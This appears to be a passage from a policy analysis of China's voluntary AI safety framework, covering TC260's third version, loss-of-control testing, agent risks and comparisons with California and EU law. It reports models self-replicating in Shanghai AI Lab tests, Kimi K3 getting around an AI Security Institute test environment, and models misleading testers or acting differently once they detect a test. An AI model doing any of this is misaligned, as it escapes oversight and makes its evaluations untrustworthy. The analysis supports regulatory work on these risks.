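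Few Chinese developers publish test results either. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released from 2021 to mid-September 2026. Researchers could match published safety results to only 31 of the models, and only nine had results by launch. The companies may have tested privately, and many of the releases predate the framework, but outsiders cannot tell from this record whether a company follows TC260's advice.

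Sheehan offers a more charitable explanation, telling ChinaTalk that Chinese developers do not add voluntary tests for frontier risks because they already have to satisfy many compulsory requirements. He said their testing is "nowhere near" the level of American laboratories. American companies have had few legal duties and put more effort into voluntary testing. If he is right, voluntary guidance on frontier risks is especially weak in China because binding rules take up the staff and time that companies would need to follow it. That would strengthen Zhang and colleagues' case for building frontier tests into registration.

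State-affiliated experts did not treat loss of control as urgent either. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published a 58-page report on AI safety. It proposed ranking risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Loss of control scored very high on severity but low on the other two, so the report ranked it a "medium-low priority", below data leaks from chatbots in certain industries. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that the four authors' affiliations include the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, so the ranking probably reflects more than one institute's opinion.

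The ranking is defensible if loss of control is unlikely in the near term, but some evidence suggests otherwise. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory put agents in situations where copying themselves might seem useful, such as a sudden rise in workload or a cut in their computing resources. More than half of the 21 models they tested tended to replicate without control. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Both results show that researchers can already test for some warning signs, though neither shows a model that people could not stop. Regulators therefore need not wait for the technology to mature before they require tests.

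The safety benchmark CAICT issued in April 2024 included questions about power-seeking by models, but CAICT's published results for 2025 covered only hallucinations (false statements by a model) and the security of coding models. In February 2026 it issued a new benchmark with a section on deception, self-awareness and loss of control, though the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these topics.

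Concordia AI began publishing results on these risks sooner. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* introduces its monitoring platform, which covers models from 15 leading developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The platform tracks risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. Concordia AI built it because developers' own assessments follow no common standard and occasional outside tests do not show change over time.

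In the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, according to headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. In August, Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform in July, so a change of method may account for some of that rise.

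These trends do not show whether the framework has worked. They cover American developers, to whom TC260's advice hardly applies, as well as Chinese ones. Stagnation is consistent with the framework having had no effect, but also with its having slowed a decline that more capable models would otherwise have brought. Comparing Chinese and foreign models before and after September 2025 would help a little, though companies everywhere changed their models and safety practices over that period. Test scores also do not show whether a developer has installed a circuit breaker or decided who may use its model.

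## Since September 2026: the third version and how the dispute stands

TC260 released *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, at the opening of Cybersecurity Week in Jinan. In the preface, the committee wrote that AI has moved from "answering questions" to "carrying out tasks" and shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate. It added that people should watch whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed their ability to foresee and control it. TC260 had placed uncontrollable AI "in the future" in 2024 and imagined a sudden leap in intelligence in 2025, but it now describes a trend that has already begun.

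### What TC260 changed

The clearest change is a new entry on models that depart from expected behaviour by breaking rules to finish a task, misleading their testers or refusing instructions. TC260 lists this among the inherent risks of models, next to false statements and weak safety mechanisms, and cites reported cases. Version 1.0 had only one sentence on such behaviour, at the end of its list. TC260 still warns separately that AI might escape human control altogether, but it now lists the early signs of that danger among ordinary model faults.

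TC260 also wrote that such behaviour makes safety tests less reliable. China's existing filing procedure sets pass marks on the assumption that a model answers testers as it would answer customers, but a model that detects a test could meet every pass mark and behave differently after launch.

In the new version, TC260 also acknowledges more frankly that others can strip out or weaken the safety mechanisms of open-weight models, and that a developer cannot repair every copy. Version 2.0's "one-click control" ran into the same difficulty. TC260 criticises closed models as well, because outsiders can hardly audit safety mechanisms that the developer designed alone.

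The principle on loss of control now ends with the aim of keeping AI always under human control, wording nearly identical to Xi Jinping's in July. To achieve this, TC260 calls for a system of laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. TC260 cannot make those laws itself, so this part is in effect a request to the bodies above it. Elsewhere in the principles, TC260 calls innovation the "first priority" and proposes only to study common norms for catastrophic risks.

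Version 3.0 grades risk by the same three main factors as version 2.0, so a powerful model that its developer keeps in-house could still receive a low grade. According to China Central Television's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), the new version puts more weight on matching measures to the level of risk and on making them workable.

### Sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which the authorities let a company test a new product under relaxed or adapted rules. Version 3.0 has a separate section on sandboxes, which TC260 wants to be flexible, dynamic and controllable. According to the principles, sandboxes are meant to leave room to make and correct mistakes with new technology.

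Regulators trying to prevent loss of control lack agreed thresholds for when an agent is too independent, and supervised trials in sandboxes might supply the evidence to set some. But companies join sandboxes mainly for relief from rules they would otherwise have to follow. A developer with no binding duty to test for loss of control gains no relief on that point, and one that does not want to be supervised can stay out. Sandboxes are therefore more likely to help regulators write a rule on loss of control than to replace one.

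### Four questions for the agent appendix

The third version gives more new space to agents than to any other topic. The longest of its three appendices, at nine pages, covers managing their risks, and the main text sorts those risks into four groups: misuse of identities and permissions, faulty reasoning and planning, unsafe use of tools, and corrupted or stolen memory. In July, TC260 had already released a practice guideline on deploying and using agents. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*, a notice from an American technology trade body, summarises it.

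The principles call for separate responsibilities for model developers, service providers and users. These are harder to divide for agents than for chatbots. One company may train the model, a second build the agent and a third supply a plug-in, while the user decides which accounts the agent can open. If the agent then deletes a customer's files, each of them can blame another.

An AI agent's actions are easier to inspect than version 2.0's circuit breaker for undefined "extreme situations". An inspector with access to an agent's logs can check whether it used a permission its owner had not granted or called a tool outside an approved list. Planning errors are harder to check, because the inspector must first establish what the user meant. A measure on permissions is therefore easier to turn into a test with a pass mark than a measure on loss of control in general.

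Li Yangchun, of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft version 3.0, told China Central Television that assessment should combine companies' own evaluations, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. That is a sensible design, and more than TC260 offered for the circuit breaker. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, which also helped draft the framework, acknowledged in the same report that compliance testing still had gaps, with no regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components or how well safety guardrails work.

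Like the rest of the framework, the appendix imposes no penalty of its own for noncompliance. Its measures on permissions and tools are better suited to inspection than anything version 2.0 offered on loss of control, but no regulator is required to inspect them.

### Wen Yuheng's benchmark

Wen Yuheng, an associate professor of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, gives the most direct answer to the charge that the framework is voluntary. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen grants that version 3.0 is "not mandatory" but calls it a benchmark that regulators "may follow" when they manage the risks of AI products. Wen adds that companies that adopt it will find it easier to win users' trust.

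The Chinese text of the interview, in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), is somewhat stronger. In it, Wen calls the framework a measuring stick that regulators can hold up against companies, and concludes that companies should meet it first. This claim is more about behaviour than law, because a company that expects the CAC to consult the framework has a reason to follow it, whatever its formal status.

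This has some merit, since companies filing a chatbot already adjust to expectations that no official source fully explains. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) takes its title from Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. China's filing procedure is a release gate of a kind. An official could plausibly ask for evidence about an agent's permissions during filing and use version 3.0 as the checklist.

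But "may" leaves the decision with the regulator. The CAC could consult the framework for one company and not for the next, or consult only the parts on content. Any power to punish a company for falling short of a benchmark would still have to come from a law or rule. A company also cannot tell in advance how much is enough, because many of the recommendations set no measurable threshold.

Wen's point about trust is weaker. Users can reward a careful developer only if they can tell who is careful, and Chinese companies have published safety results for very few of their models.

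If the CAC announced that it would use particular parts of version 3.0 when reviewing filings, Wen's defence would be much stronger. "May" would then mean something close to "will", as it did in practice for TC260-003.

### Warnings, drafts and rules since the summer

The regulator itself has begun to warn about these risks. On 10 September, four days before version 3.0, Concordia AI reported that the CAC had flagged loss of control and risks from combining AI with biology. A warning from the CAC matters more than the same warning from TC260, but this one did not change developers' legal duties.

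On 23 September, Concordia AI examined version 3.0 for what it revealed about China's position before Xi met President Trump. The framework can serve foreign negotiations as well as domestic planning. TC260 names the World AI Cooperation Organization as a platform for aligning rules and standards, and wants a global framework with broad support. In *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, Lim (2026) sees Beijing as seeking an equal role in setting international AI standards. The summit is unlikely to explain the release date, however, because every version has come out during the same annual September campaign.

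A law would do more to settle the dispute than either. In October Concordia AI covered drafts of an AI law by Chinese experts. Such drafts can influence officials, but they put no duties on frontier model developers unless the legislature adopts them. Concordia AI judged in 2025 that the legislature's plans suggested no rush to pass an AI law, and *AI Safety in China #23* described a strategy of adding AI provisions to existing laws instead. New duties therefore seem more likely to come from an amendment or a new CAC rule than from a comprehensive law.

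China had introduced new export controls on AI by late October, which Concordia AI said would not end the release of open-weight models. Export controls govern what may leave the country and do not set rules for how developers test models before using them in China.

Companies took their own safety steps over the same weeks. Concordia AI reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, and curbs on cyberattacks by Moonshot's Kimi. These steps are more encouraging than the record up to August. But the staged release came before version 3.0, and companies have commercial and diplomatic reasons to look careful, so the framework deserves at most part of the credit.

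By early December, news coverage of version 3.0 had mentioned no standard or binding rule that cites it. But version 3.0 was less than twelve weeks old, and the draft standards system had come four months after version 1.0. The next thing to look for is an updated standards system from TC260's AI safety working group, which Concordia AI had already picked out in the spring. If it sets a deadline and assigns a drafter for the agent measures, the framework's defenders will have a stronger case than any wording in version 3.0 can give them.

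### Whether China is held to a stricter standard

Defenders can also reply that critics ask more of China than of its rivals. The dispute over slowing AI development made this reply somewhat more persuasive in September. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, had proposed pacing frontier development worldwide, with China's cooperation. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman rebuked Amodei on the day TC260 released version 3.0. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, told The News International (*Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies.

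The American government did not want a slowdown either. Lee (2026) recounts in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that the two governments agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither agreed to slow down. Trump said afterwards that he still meant to outpace China. Beijing's refusal is poor evidence that it is insincere about what TC260 wrote, because a government can reject a foreign timetable and still regulate its own companies.

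The closest match for the framework is the commitment that American companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. It is only "morally binding", so a company that breaks it risks its reputation but faces no legal penalty under the commitment itself. Its one advantage over the framework is that each signatory has made a promise in its own name that the public can hold it to. TC260's recommendations address whole classes of companies, none of which has to promise anything. Even so, anyone who praises the American commitment as a safeguard and dismisses the framework because it is voluntary is applying a double standard.

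California and the European Union have gone further by imposing legal duties on developers of the most capable models. California did so through SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the EU through the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

| Question | Framework 3.0 | SB 53 | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Nobody is obliged to; it addresses developers, providers and users | Mainly developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market |
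| What must they do? | Follow recommendations of varying precision | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents | Test models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents |
| Who checks? | No body has a duty to check | California's emergency office receives reports; the attorney general enforces | The European Commission's AI Office |
| What if they fail? | Nothing by itself | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

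Neither law is very strict about what companies must do. Under SB 53, each company writes its own safety framework and chooses its own thresholds, so it can comply with a framework that promises little. But once it publishes the framework, it must follow it. SB 53 also requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which China's filing procedure does not cover.

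The CAC can, however, keep a public chatbot off the market until it is satisfied, while neither SB 53 nor the EU rules require a developer to obtain approval before release. Chinese AI regulation as a whole does have enforcement powers, mostly over content and services offered to the public.

The charge of unequal treatment does not apply to some critics. Zhang and colleagues, for example, want legal duties because voluntary promises failed among foreign companies as well as Chinese ones. Pointing out that American companies have also signed something unenforceable gives them another example to support their case.

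The most useful comparison for TC260 is the EU, whose arrangement resembles the one that worked for Chinese chatbots. The AI Act sets a general duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice supplies the detail, including loss of control as a risk to assess. A company that does not sign the code must show the AI Office another way of meeting the duty. A Chinese company that does not follow version 3.0 on loss of control does not have to show anyone an alternative, because no Chinese rule yet requires it to assess that risk.
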